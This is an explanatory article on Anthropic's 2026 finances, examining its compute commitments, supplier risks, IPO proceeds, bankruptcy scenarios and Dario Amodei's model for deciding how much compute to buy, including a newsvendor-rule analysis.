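Anthropic may be unable to use or pay for the compute it ordered, but its suppliers may also fail to deliver it. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that some of them depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. If that financing became unavailable or more expensive, the capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered."

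The $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments includes contracts that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or permits. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. Lambda, another company that rents out AI chips, missed a deadline for leasing a facility, and Anthropic may now terminate $34.9 billion of their contract, as the industry analyst Nick Patience noted on 19 November. Including up to $44.6 billion at Nscale, as much as $79.5 billion of capacity may never exist.

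Smaller suppliers were having trouble borrowing by then. Patience reported that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest of them, yielded around 15%. Nvidia had said it would support such companies only once they had their own financing and working capacity. In late October Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk had an interest in making those companies look weak, because he runs SpaceX, which competes with them for Anthropic's business, but CoreWeave's bond yield is consistent with his claim. Even Broadcom sought $60 billion of debt to fund its chips, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

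These failures would hurt Anthropic if demand stayed strong, but they might save it from bankruptcy in the situation Amodei fears. If AI revenue disappointed everywhere, lenders would probably refuse to finance new data centers, especially ones whose only tenant was a struggling AI company. Suppliers would then fail to meet their contract conditions, and Anthropic would lose the capacity but no longer owe some of its future payments. Its commitments would fall along with its revenue, a possibility missing from the simple version of the bankruptcy argument.

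This protection would save Anthropic little in the near term, though. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, so canceling all of it would remove about 6% of the $69.8 billion Anthropic expects to pay in that period. The protection is also least likely to help with the contracts Anthropic finds hardest to escape, which are its minimum-spend contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Those companies can fund their data centers from other businesses, so they are the least likely to fail to deliver.

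## What bankruptcy would mean for Anthropic

If suppliers fail to deliver, Anthropic may owe less than it promised, but it will still need enough money to pay the rest when the bills arrive. Amodei told Patel "you go bankrupt" without saying what kind of failure he meant. People use "bankrupt" for at least four kinds, and a company can suffer one without the others.

| Kind of failure | What it means | Anthropic in 2026 |
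|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | Running the business costs more than it brings in | $693 million in the first half, $567 million in the third quarter |
| Cash shortage, or illiquidity | The company can't pay a bill that is due now | no: $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June |
| Insolvency | The company owes more than the business is worth | no: investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November |
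| Court filing | The company asks a court for protection from its creditors | no |

An operating loss is the mildest of these, and many healthy companies have reported one for years. Rijo reported that Anthropic's third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

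The cash shortage in Amodei's arithmetic is temporary, because on the fivefold path Anthropic eventually earns back the cost of the trillion-dollar contract. Anthropic would file for bankruptcy only if nobody would lend it the money it needed in the meantime. An American company usually files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets it keep operating while it negotiates how much its creditors will get.

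Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments don't yet appear as debts on its balance sheet, because the suppliers haven't delivered the computing capacity. The company could therefore look solvent until the payments started, even if it was heading for bankruptcy.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but very little of that was money it spent. In *Anthropic's Financial Situation May Explain Why Dario Amodei Looks So Terrified*, however, Wilkins (2026) took the loss as evidence of "runaway spending". Parekh broke the loss down as follows.

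| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion |
| Similar change on agreements to sell more notes | $8.8 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Other items, by subtraction | a gain of about $1.1 billion |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $10 billion to a company worth $1 trillion, in return for a note convertible into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $1.5 trillion, the note is worth $15 billion. The note counts as debt in the company's accounts, so the company records a $5 billion loss, even though it will settle the note in shares.

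So Anthropic reported an enormous loss because investors thought it was worth much more than before. If its value had collapsed, the same rule would have produced a gain. Net loss is therefore a misleading measure of how close Anthropic was to bankruptcy in 2026. The third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion had mostly the same cause, according to Nolan. Mowshowitz regarded the notes as effectively converted already, and Amazon's notes became shares when Anthropic went public.

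Cash flow is a better guide. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company had about $3.45 billion of this left after paying for equipment. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion. It could not have had that much left if it had lost $80.7 billion in cash in six months.

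The positive cash flow is less useful for predicting Anthropic's future finances, because it came before most of the company's large contracts had begun. Sean notes that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity.

### What the share sale added

News reports put Anthropic's share sale at $81.3 billion, which was the size of the offering when trading began. About $2.0 billion went to the seven co-founders, who sold 23.65 million of their own shares, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares from the company for $12.2 billion.

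When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion. It also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

Some of that money had already been promised. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's $10 billion purchase reduced a $20 billion financing commitment to $10 billion, and that AMD's $2.5 billion purchase used up half of a $5 billion commitment. The sales therefore added about $104.5 billion to the funding Anthropic could already have hoped for. Getting the other $12.5 billion in cash was still useful because the original commitments had conditions. AMD's depended on deliveries of its chips, which Anthropic might not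 want if it were short of customers.

### A year without growth

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for the year to September 2027, it would take in $67.8 billion. Its compute commitments for that year come to $70.7 billion, and it also has to pay its staff and other costs.

The second-quarter accounts allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's costs other than compute. Revenue was $11.6 billion, and the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay, was 19%. That implies costs of about $9.4 billion, of which compute was $5.6 billion. The remaining $3.8 billion comes to about $15 billion a year. The test below assumes $20 billion a year because the company is growing.

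It estimates reserves of about $249 billion by adding the $117 billion from November to the $131.7 billion Anthropic held in June. The estimate ignores interest, any change in cash during the third quarter, and the company's credit line. Tully's lower figure for cash, $122 billion, would reduce the reserves by about $10 billion.

The $70.7 billion seems to include only part of the cost of short-term rentals, since it probably counts the SpaceX fees only until Anthropic could leave the contract. Keeping the rented machines for the whole year would raise the compute bill to as much as $83 billion. Short-term rentals cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and the company said they were much more expensive than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

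Whether Anthropic could give up the machines depends on why revenue was weak. If customers leave, it needs fewer machines. If competition forces it to cut prices, the same customers may send as many requests as before, so it would have to keep the machines while earning less from them. The table lists these cases separately.

| Year to September 2027 | Revenue flat | A third of business leaves | Prices fall by a third |
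|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8 billion | $45.2 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Compute | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion | $83.0 billion |
| Other costs | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Shortfall | $22.9 billion | $45.5 billion | $57.8 billion |
| Reserves left | $226 billion | $203 billion | $191 billion |

Anthropic survives the year easily in all three cases. A sudden loss of a third of its revenue would be a disaster for the share price but would leave the company with more than three-quarters of its reserves. Even the flat case is somewhat pessimistic, since Anthropic's run-rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October.

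### The years after September 2027

The commitments would be harder to cover in later years. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. With other costs of $20 billion a year, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $137 billion, twice its third-quarter pace, to stop drawing on its reserves.

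If revenue never grew, the company would lose about $69 billion a year from October 2027, and its reserves would run out almost exactly at the end of 2030. If a third of the business left and never came back, the company would lose $92 billion a year, run out of reserves in December 2029, and be about $96 billion short by the end of 2030.

The other costs matter a great deal over such a long period. Spread over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, the commitments exceed the reserves by $47.7 billion a year. So, to last until then without raising more money,

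average yearly revenue ≥ $47.7 billion + other yearly costs

With other costs of $20 billion, the minimum is $67.7 billion. If other costs averaged $40 billion, which is plausible for a company that keeps hiring, the minimum would be $87.7 billion, and even October's run-rate would fall short of it.

These dates are approximate and could be too early or too late. The payments probably aren't spread evenly, so one expensive year could exhaust the reserves sooner. But about $209 billion of the commitments due after September 2027 are conditional or can be terminated. If a little under half of that amount were due before 2031 and Anthropic avoided paying any of that portion, the $96 billion gap would close. The company could also sublet machines it didn't need, though probably at a low price.

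The test also assumes that suppliers and investors would not react until the money ran out. Suppliers who saw Anthropic losing $70 billion a year would ask for deposits, and investors would want to know in 2028 how it planned to pay in 2030. A crisis would probably start well before Anthropic ran out of money. But Anthropic would also have several years to stop signing contracts and cut costs.

With the contracts it has signed, Anthropic needs its revenue to roughly double from its third-quarter level and stay there. That is far less growth than in Amodei's example, where the trillion-dollar order required revenue to grow a hundredfold in two years. Anthropic will sign more contracts, though, and each one will raise the revenue it needs.

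### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers could quickly cause its revenue to fall by a third, though this isn't a forecast. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay based on usage, and that contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

By June, customers had contracted for $10.8 billion of future services, equal to only about two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Even if all of that revenue arrived within the year, it would cover about 15% of the compute payments due by September 2027.

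This mismatch is why the company warned that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments. Kahn wrote that the mismatch could squeeze Anthropic badly if business conditions changed. Customers who have the right to leave may not want to, since a firm whose programmers depend on Claude Code would find it disruptive to switch. But switching is much easier than moving a factory, because a programmer can send the same request to a rival's model. A customer can also shift half its work without canceling anything.

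Anthropic's remedy, the discounted contracts with a minimum spend, shifts part of its forecasting problem to customers, who have to guess how much AI they will need in two or three years. The discount compensates them for this risk. Customers will presumably ask for a larger discount if they expect prices to fall anyway, but the contracts help Anthropic most when prices are falling.

The contracts also protect Anthropic less than their total value implies. A software startup that has promised to spend $50 million a year on Claude may fail in the same slump that hurts Anthropic. A large bank would survive, but it could ask for easier terms in return for renewing. To cover half of next year's compute payments, Anthropic would need about $35 billion of firm orders for that year alone, more than three times the total it had in June for all future years.

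### Whether any hedge would help

Amodei claimed that "no hedge on earth" could save Anthropic after a trillion-dollar order. The reserves Anthropic has built up since February allow a better test of that claim. If a one-year delay left a $609 billion gap, reserves of $249 billion would last from January 2028 until mid-April.

To cover the other $360 billion, Anthropic would have to raise about three times what it raised in November, within a few months of a terrible miss. The $12.5 billion that Google and AMD might still provide would cover about five days of losses. A bet against AI stocks would pay out in a slump, but probably no one could take the other side of it for hundreds of billions of dollars. So Amodei was right that cash, new shares and ordinary hedges could not cover a miss this large.

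Amodei didn't mention renegotiation, which would reduce the bill itself. With $249 billion in reserve, and ignoring other costs, the delayed company could survive a bill of about $600 billion a year if tenfold growth resumed. Its suppliers would have to give up or postpone about 40% of what it owed them. That is a lot to ask, but they might get less if the company filed for bankruptcy.

In a Chapter 11 case, a company can reject contracts it no longer wants. The supplier then has a claim for damages, which usually ranks with the other unsecured debts and may be paid at only a fraction of its face value. For leases on buildings, the law also caps the claim. A landlord with 15 years left at a steady $1 billion a year could claim about $2.25 billion for the lost future rent, instead of $15 billion. Suppliers would know this, which gives Anthropic some bargaining power even before it files.

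Several of those suppliers also own Anthropic shares. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, before the extra shares that the banks bought. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Google's stake is worth about $200 billion, much more than the $121.3 billion minimum on its entire cloud contract. If Anthropic's value fell to $300 billion, Google's stake would still be worth about $40 billion. If a bankruptcy filing would wipe out that stake, and waiting a year for the roughly $17 billion it was owed would prevent the filing, Google would be better off waiting.

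But Google would do even better if Amazon made the sacrifice instead. Each supplier has a reason to hold out while the others give way, and with this many suppliers the talks could easily fail. Google also sells its own Gemini models and might gain customers if Anthropic collapsed. Broadcom's main reason to keep Anthropic alive is the debt it has guaranteed on chips leased to Anthropic. It has guaranteed about $29 billion of that debt and bought only about $1 billion of Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

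Anthropic's cash is a good hedge against the contracts it has signed. The company raised the money while investors were enthusiastic, and it would cover the shortfall if revenue disappointed for years. Amodei's claim that no hedge could prevent bankruptcy is true of a compute order several times larger than any reserve a company could build. That may be the best reason not to place such an order.

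In a bankruptcy, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also lose control of Anthropic and its models, which wouldn't happen from a shortage of money alone. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and the trust, an independent body meant to protect the company's public mission, elects four of its seven directors. A Chapter 11 plan often cancels the old shares and gives new ones to creditors, so control could pass to whoever was owed the most. Someone who cares about how Anthropic develops AI could reasonably fear bankruptcy more than an investor would, since an investor can lose only the money invested.

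### Global Crossing

The telecom companies of the late 1990s made a similar bet on demand, and Global Crossing is one of the best-known failures. Founded in 1997, it borrowed billions of dollars to lay fiber-optic cables under the oceans and between cities. Many in the industry repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was roughly doubling each year. Traffic grew quickly, but not nearly enough to fill the cables that Global Crossing and its rivals had built.

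Prices for capacity collapsed, and Global Crossing filed under Chapter 11 in January 2002. It listed $22.4 billion of assets and $12.4 billion of debts, which made it solvent on paper, but those values turned out to be badly wrong. An investor from Singapore eventually paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company, implying a total value of about $400 million, and the old shareholders got nothing.

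The case supports Amodei's point that a company can be right about a technology and still be ruined by overestimating growth. It also shows that some companies can raise money in a slump. Level 3, which had built its own network, raised $500 million from Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway and two fund managers in July 2002. It survived and bought Global Crossing in 2011.

Anthropic is in a much stronger position than Global Crossing was. It has large reserves, little ordinary debt and, in 2026, more demand for compute than the industry can easily supply. Global Crossing swapped capacity with other carriers and counted some of the proceeds in the revenue figures it showed investors, which made demand look stronger than it was. Some money also circulates between Anthropic and its suppliers, which buy its shares while it buys their compute. But share sales aren't revenue, and most of Anthropic's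 revenue comes from businesses that use Claude.

The falling prices are a closer parallel. New equipment let each fiber carry far more traffic, so old capacity lost value even as traffic grew. Better chips or more efficient models could do the same to AI compute, and Anthropic would still owe the original rent on its old machines. Anthropic's risk is worse in one respect, because its chip leases run for five years and most of that time would be gone if demand came three years late. Undersea cables last about 25 years, so Global Crossing's could still carry the traffic when it came.

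## Buying too little, and how to choose an amount

A company could avoid Global Crossing's mistake by ordering very little compute. Its bills would be small, but it would have to turn customers away or take chips from its own researchers. Amodei described this trade-off to Patel with a simplified model of an AI company's profits.

### Amodei's model of profit

The company in the model pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for inference and half for training. The $50 billion of inference supports $150 billion of revenue, or $3 for every dollar spent on inference. Compute is the only cost, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

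The company owes the $100 billion for compute however much service customers want. If they want only $100 billion of service, the company breaks even, and the compute they don't use goes to research. If they want $200 billion, profit doubles and the researchers lose a third of their compute.

| Customer demand | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $17 billion | $83 billion | –$50 billion |
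| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | none |
| $150 billion, as planned | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | $67 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | none | $200 billion |

Amodei concluded that an AI company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates demand. Patel asked whether Anthropic was forecasting a profit for 2028 because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei said no, explaining that the 2028 figure was the company's best guess and that a company that predicted demand correctly every year would be profitable every year.

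That answer fits the model better than his original claim does. In the model, a company makes a $50 billion profit if its forecast is exactly right, and it loses money only if demand is more than a third below the forecast. So a profit means the company bought too little only when the profit is larger than planned.

The break-even point has a simple form. Let *r* be the share of compute that goes to research and *m* the revenue from each dollar of inference. The profit on each dollar of compute is

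*m*(1 − *r*) − 1

which is positive when *r* is less than 1 − 1/*m*. That last quantity is the gross margin on inference, which here is two-thirds. An AI company can therefore spend half its compute on research and still make money, as long as its gross margin stays above 50%. Amodei expected the industry to settle into roughly this position, because a company that did no research would soon have an outdated model and one that served no customers couldn't pay for more compute.

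### The shortage of spring 2026

Demand exceeded Anthropic's expectations within weeks of the interview. Its revenue run-rate rose from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April, according to VentureBeat. Amodei blamed the shortage of compute on the annualized 80-fold growth he announced at the developer conference on 6 May. VentureBeat quoted him there as having planned "for a world of 10x growth per year", though in the CEOInterviews transcript tenfold growth was the top of his range.

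VentureBeat also wrote that growth had beaten the company's forecasts by a factor of eight, which makes the error sound much larger than it was. Eighty-fold growth over a year means tripling in a quarter, and tenfold growth means multiplying by about 1.8 in a quarter. By the end of March, revenue was about 70% above the top of Anthropic's planned range. That still meant a serious shortage of compute for a company that needs a year or two to get more data centers.

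In April Anthropic acknowledged "inevitable strain on our infrastructure", which had made its service slower and less reliable for customers, especially at peak hours. Customers also complained that spring about several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code, which the company traced to three software bugs rather than the shortage.

It is harder to tell how many customers the shortage drove away. The number of businesses paying more than $1 million a year doubled between February and early May, to over 1,000, so large customers were arriving much faster than they left. Growth slowed in the summer, but Mowshowitz attributed that to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, to customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and possibly to the season. The shortage may have contributed to the models' weakness, since a company short of chips can train less,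 and sales figures alone can't separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of weaker models.

On the day of Amodei's remark, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Most of the capacity Anthropic had ordered from cloud companies wasn't due until late 2026 or early 2027, but SpaceX had bought more than it needed, because its own chatbot, Grok, had never attracted enough users. Renting that excess let Anthropic recover quickly from having bought too little compute.

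### What the shortage did to profits

By Amodei's reasoning, a company with this much unexpected demand should have been very profitable. The table shows Anthropic's results for the first three quarters of 2026. The second- and third-quarter figures come from Cape Fear Advisors and Rijo. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) put the first-half compute bill at $8.9 billion.

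| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue | Revenue minus compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 70 cents | $1.4 billion | –$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | $6.0 billion | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | $7.1 billion | –$567 million |

Revenue was ahead of even the tenfold path in all three quarters, yet Anthropic made an operating profit in only one. Amodei's model doesn't predict this, mainly because compute is its only cost. Anthropic also pays salaries, grants its employees shares and has many other expenses, which came to $7.7 billion in the third quarter. Whether it made a profit is therefore weak evidence of whether it forecast demand correctly.

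Compute spending per dollar of revenue is a better test. Until June it fell, as Amodei's model predicts, from about 70 cents to 48 as customers filled the capacity Anthropic had already bought. In the third quarter it rose to 58 cents, even though revenue grew by nearly half. Anthropic attributed the increase to the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute it rented that quarter.

That was about half the compute Anthropic used in the quarter. Most or all of that half probably came from SpaceX, though Anthropic doesn't name the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that an unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion that quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

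If compute had still cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have spent about $1.7 billion less and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. It would also have made a profit at the higher cost of compute if it hadn't had $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges. Nolan reported that on the adjusted measure, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay, profit rose slightly while the margin fell from 19% to 15%. So the shortage made Anthropic's growth much less profitable, but it caused the loss only in combination with the donation charges.

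The $1.7 billion also gives a rough idea of the premium for short-term compute. If the premium accounts for all of it, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic paid about 50% more. The true premium could be higher, because efficiency gains were reducing costs at the same time, or lower, if Anthropic used some of the new machines for additional research.

Amodei's model can account for all this if the company can rent compute. Suppose demand is $200 billion and the company wants to keep its even split between inference and research. It needs $133 billion of compute and has $100 billion. If it rents the rest at a 50% premium, it pays another $50 billion and makes a profit of $50 billion, the same as it planned. Revenue is a third higher, but profit has fallen from 33% of revenue to 25%. A company that buys too little earns the windfall Amodei described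 only if it uses less compute for research.

Anthropic apparently didn't let research shrink much. Downing reported that less than a third of its compute in the first half of 2026 served customers, compared with half in Amodei's model, and that most of the rest went to research and development. Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the total. (He also gave a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, but this is larger than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

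According to Amodei, demand determines how Anthropic splits its compute between inference and research. But in the spring, Anthropic was using most of its compute for research even though its servers were overloaded at peak hours. It may not have been able to quickly switch the research machines to serving customers, or it may have thought the research was worth more than smoother service, in which case it was choosing the split itself.

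### Whether the caution was a mistake

In April, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, sent its investors a memo that described Anthropic as short of compute, with 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 compared with OpenAI's 1.9, according to Quartz (2026). In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, the analyst Tae Kim thought the press had too readily accepted Amodei's portrayal of his competitors as reckless. To him, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly looked right to have bought more compute, and Anthropic was likely to suffer for having underestimated demand.

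OpenAI's Denise Dresser made the same criticism in a leaked memo. The Indian Panorama's *AI market is ours* quotes her as writing that Anthropic's "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute is showing up in the product". Both OpenAI memos came from a company competing with Anthropic for investors and customers. But Anthropic had admitted that its service was strained, so the product problem Dresser described was real.

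The same report noted that Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate was higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI disputed the comparison, arguing that Anthropic's way of counting sales through Amazon and Google added about $8 billion. Even so, Anthropic had at least come close to OpenAI's revenue with less compute, which suggests that the shortage hadn't yet done great damage.

Amodei replied in May that nobody could reasonably have planned for such growth, which he called "just crazy". He said Anthropic would pass on new capacity to customers as soon as it could. In February he had already accepted some risk of such a shortage. As a longer-term remedy, the prospectus describes gradually replacing the short-term rentals with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct. Forlini noted that the prospectus also lists failing to secure enough compute among the company's significant risks.

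Kim and OpenAI were right that Anthropic would have earned more in 2026 with a larger order, but that is true of nearly every cautious purchase that turns out well. Whether Amodei should have ordered more when he didn't know what demand would be depends on how likely he was to order too much or too little, and how bad each error would have been.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have a standard answer to this problem, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let *c*ᵤ be the cost of being one unit short and *c*ₒ the cost of having one unit left over. The seller considers one more paper at a time. If *F* is the chance that demand will be no higher than the current order, an extra paper goes to waste with probability *F* and prevents a lost sale with probability 1 − *F*. Buying it is worthwhile as long as

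(1 − *F*) · *c*ᵤ > *F* · *c*ₒ

The seller should therefore stop when

*F* = *c*ᵤ / (*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ)

The best order is a percentile of demand that depends only on the two costs. If those costs are equal, the seller orders enough to meet median demand. If running short costs more, the seller orders for a higher percentile and usually has papers left over.

In Amodei's model, a dollar of inference compute brings in $3, so each dollar of compute the company needs but didn't buy costs it $2 of profit. Each dollar of compute it buys but doesn't need costs it $1. The rule gives 2/(2 + 1), so the company should buy enough to meet demand at the 67th percentile. It should then expect to run short about one year in three, so a single year of shortage, like 2026, isn't evidence that it ordered badly.

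When spare compute is worthless, this percentile equals the gross margin, since (*m* − 1)/*m* equals 1 − 1/*m*. Anthropic's actual margin on serving customers was higher than in the model. By Kahn's figures, it spent $2.4 billion to serve $16.3 billion of revenue, a margin of about 85%, so under the rule it would buy for the 85th percentile. Good margins do give Anthropic a buffer against buying the wrong amount, as Amodei told Patel, but they also increase the profit lost on each missed sale, which is a reason to buy more.

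Turning the percentile into dollars requires a forecast. Amodei hasn't published his, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a company thinks its revenue at the end of 2027 is equally likely to be above or below $250 billion, Amodei's fivefold case. It sees a one-in-ten chance of more than $1 trillion, his tenfold case, and a one-in-ten chance of less than $62.5 billion, with the logarithm of revenue following a bell curve. As in his model, the company buys a dollar of training compute with each dollar of inference compute. It considers the planned training worth what it costs.

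| What happens after a wrong order | Cost of a missing dollar | Cost of a spare dollar | Percentile | Revenue to buy for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses sales, or has idle machines | $2.00 | $1.00 | 67th | $398 billion |
| It loses sales, or gives spare machines to research | $2.00 | $0.50 | 80th | $621 billion |
| It rents at a 50% premium, or has idle machines | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd | $157 billion |
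| It rents at a 50% premium, or gives spare machines to research | $0.50 | $0.50 | 50th | $250 billion |

### What spare and missing compute really cost

Spare chips are more useful than unsold newspapers because researchers can use them. The table assumes that each spare dollar of compute produces research worth 50 cents. This halves the cost of overbuying and raises the best order from enough compute to serve $398 billion of revenue to enough for $621 billion.

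Amodei's own argument about diminishing returns suggests that 50 cents is too low. If research improves with the logarithm of compute, the value of one more dollar of compute is inversely proportional to the amount already in use, so doubling research compute halves that value. In his model, research starts with half the machines, so its compute can at most double, even if every customer leaves. If the last dollar of planned research was worth $1, the last dollar of spare compute is therefore worth at least 50 cents, and more if some customers stay. When demand is a third below forecast, the spare compute is worth an average of 86 cents on the dollar.

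A company may not have enough good researchers or ideas to use twice as many machines. But if Amodei uses diminishing returns to argue against buying a trillion dollars of compute, the same logarithmic returns imply that a moderate surplus wastes little.

Research can soften a shortage as well. A company with too many customers can serve them on its researchers' machines, so it loses some research instead of $3 of revenue. If it always does this, both errors become cheap, and the best order stays close to the amount needed for average demand. Take a company that expects demand of either $100 billion or $200 billion, with equal odds. It should buy compute *C* (in billions of dollars) until the last dollar of research is worth $1 on average:

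½ · [50/(*C* − 33.3) + 50/(*C* − 66.7)] = 1

The company would buy about $105 billion of compute, only 5% more than if it knew demand would be $150 billion. Research is therefore a reason to order much more only if the company protects its research during shortages, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2026.

The option to rent is a reason to order less. A company that can get machines quickly at a 50% premium loses 50 cents, instead of $2, for each dollar of compute it failed to order, and the best advance order drops to the 33rd percentile. On this view, Amodei's caution in early 2026 looks good, because Anthropic ordered too little, paid extra for a few months and kept growing.

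This was partly luck, however. Nobody had promised in 2025 that SpaceX would have a large, half-used data center to rent in May 2026, and Anthropic's service suffered until then. A shortage can also cost more than the immediate lost sales. If each dollar of lost profit leads to another dollar lost later, because the customer has moved to a rival, a missing dollar of compute costs $4 instead of $2. The rule then gives the 80th percentile even when spare machines are useless.

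Whether Amodei's order is too small or too large depends on these costs. With the same forecast and margins, plausible order sizes in the table range from $157 billion to $621 billion.

### Being able to pay in a bad year

The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit, which makes sense for someone who will sell papers again tomorrow. It treats a loss of $500 billion as 500 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. For a company that can't raise $500 billion, the larger loss is much more than 500 times as bad, because it ends the business and eliminates all its later profits.

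Amodei has described a different rule for this danger. In December 2025, he said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of compute it was confident it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. Only one in ten outcomes would be worse than that scenario. He added that he expected the company to be okay in "almost all worlds".

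Put as a formula, the largest bill the company can accept is

*B* = *D*₁₀ + *S*/*T*

where *D*₁₀ is yearly revenue in the 10th-percentile case, *S* is the company's savings and *T* is the number of years it wants to be able to hold out. This ignores salaries and other costs. The company should work out both amounts, the one that maximizes average profit and the one it can afford in a bad year, and order the smaller.

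The two amounts respond in opposite ways to uncertainty. The next table assumes that the company has $249 billion in reserves, the amount estimated earlier for Anthropic after its share sale, and that it prepares for two bad years. Half its compute is for training, so it spends two-thirds of the revenue it plans for on compute. In the wide forecast, used above, median revenue is $250 billion, but revenue could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as much. The narrow forecast has the same median, but its range is only from half to double.

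| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th-percentile revenue | $125 billion | $62.5 billion |
| 90th-percentile revenue | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Yearly bill under the newsvendor rule | $210 billion | $266 billion |
| Largest yearly bill it could pay in a bad year | $250 billion | $187 billion |
| What it should order | $210 billion | $187 billion |

With the narrow forecast, the company can afford the order that maximizes its average profit, so the fear of bankruptcy doesn't change how much it buys. With the wide forecast, the newsvendor rule calls for a larger order because there is more to gain if demand is high. But a bad year is also worse, so the company can safely pay for less. The fear of bankruptcy then reduces its order by about 30%.

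This is probably the best case for Amodei's position. The wider his range for revenue, the less he can safely buy, however confident he is about the technology. If Patel is right about the value of spare compute for research, the order under the newsvendor rule rises from $266 billion to $414 billion in the wide case. But the largest bill the company can pay in a bad year is still $187 billion, because the research doesn't help pay that year's bills. When the danger of bankruptcy sets the amount, agreement between the two men about the value of research wouldn't change the order.

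More cash would change it, as would contracts the company can leave early, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX. If the company could rent extra compute at a modest premium whenever it ran short, the newsvendor order in the wide case would be only about $105 billion a year, well below what it could afford. It would then be limiting its advance orders because they were a poor deal, not because it feared bankruptcy.

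Amodei didn't say how long Anthropic should be able to keep paying in the 10th-percentile case, and the spending limit depends heavily on that. In the wide forecast, a company that prepares for one bad year can accept a bill of about $312 billion. The limit falls to $187 billion if it prepares for two bad years, and to $112 billion if it prepares for all five years of the contract in his trillion-dollar example. The company could place the full newsvendor order of $266 billion under the first limit, but would have to cut it by more than half under the last.

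A one-in-ten risk is also fairly high for a company to take repeatedly. If Anthropic made an independent bet of this kind every year for five years, the chance of at least one result below the 10th percentile would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A company that can just pay its bills at the 10th percentile might still survive the 8th by raising money or renegotiating, and savings from a few good years would help. But if Amodei wants Anthropic to be safe in "almost all worlds" over a decade, the 10th percentile is a rather loose standard, and he would have to buy less compute than that standard implies or keep a large reserve.

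## Rivals' larger bets, and whether Anthropic kept to its own rule

Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to pay for its compute even in a bad year, and he told Patel he doubted that every rival had checked whether it could do the same. He said some companies were "YOLOing", slang for taking big risks without worrying about the consequences. He described them as committing $100 billion here and $100 billion there, and he had the impression they had "not written down the spreadsheet".

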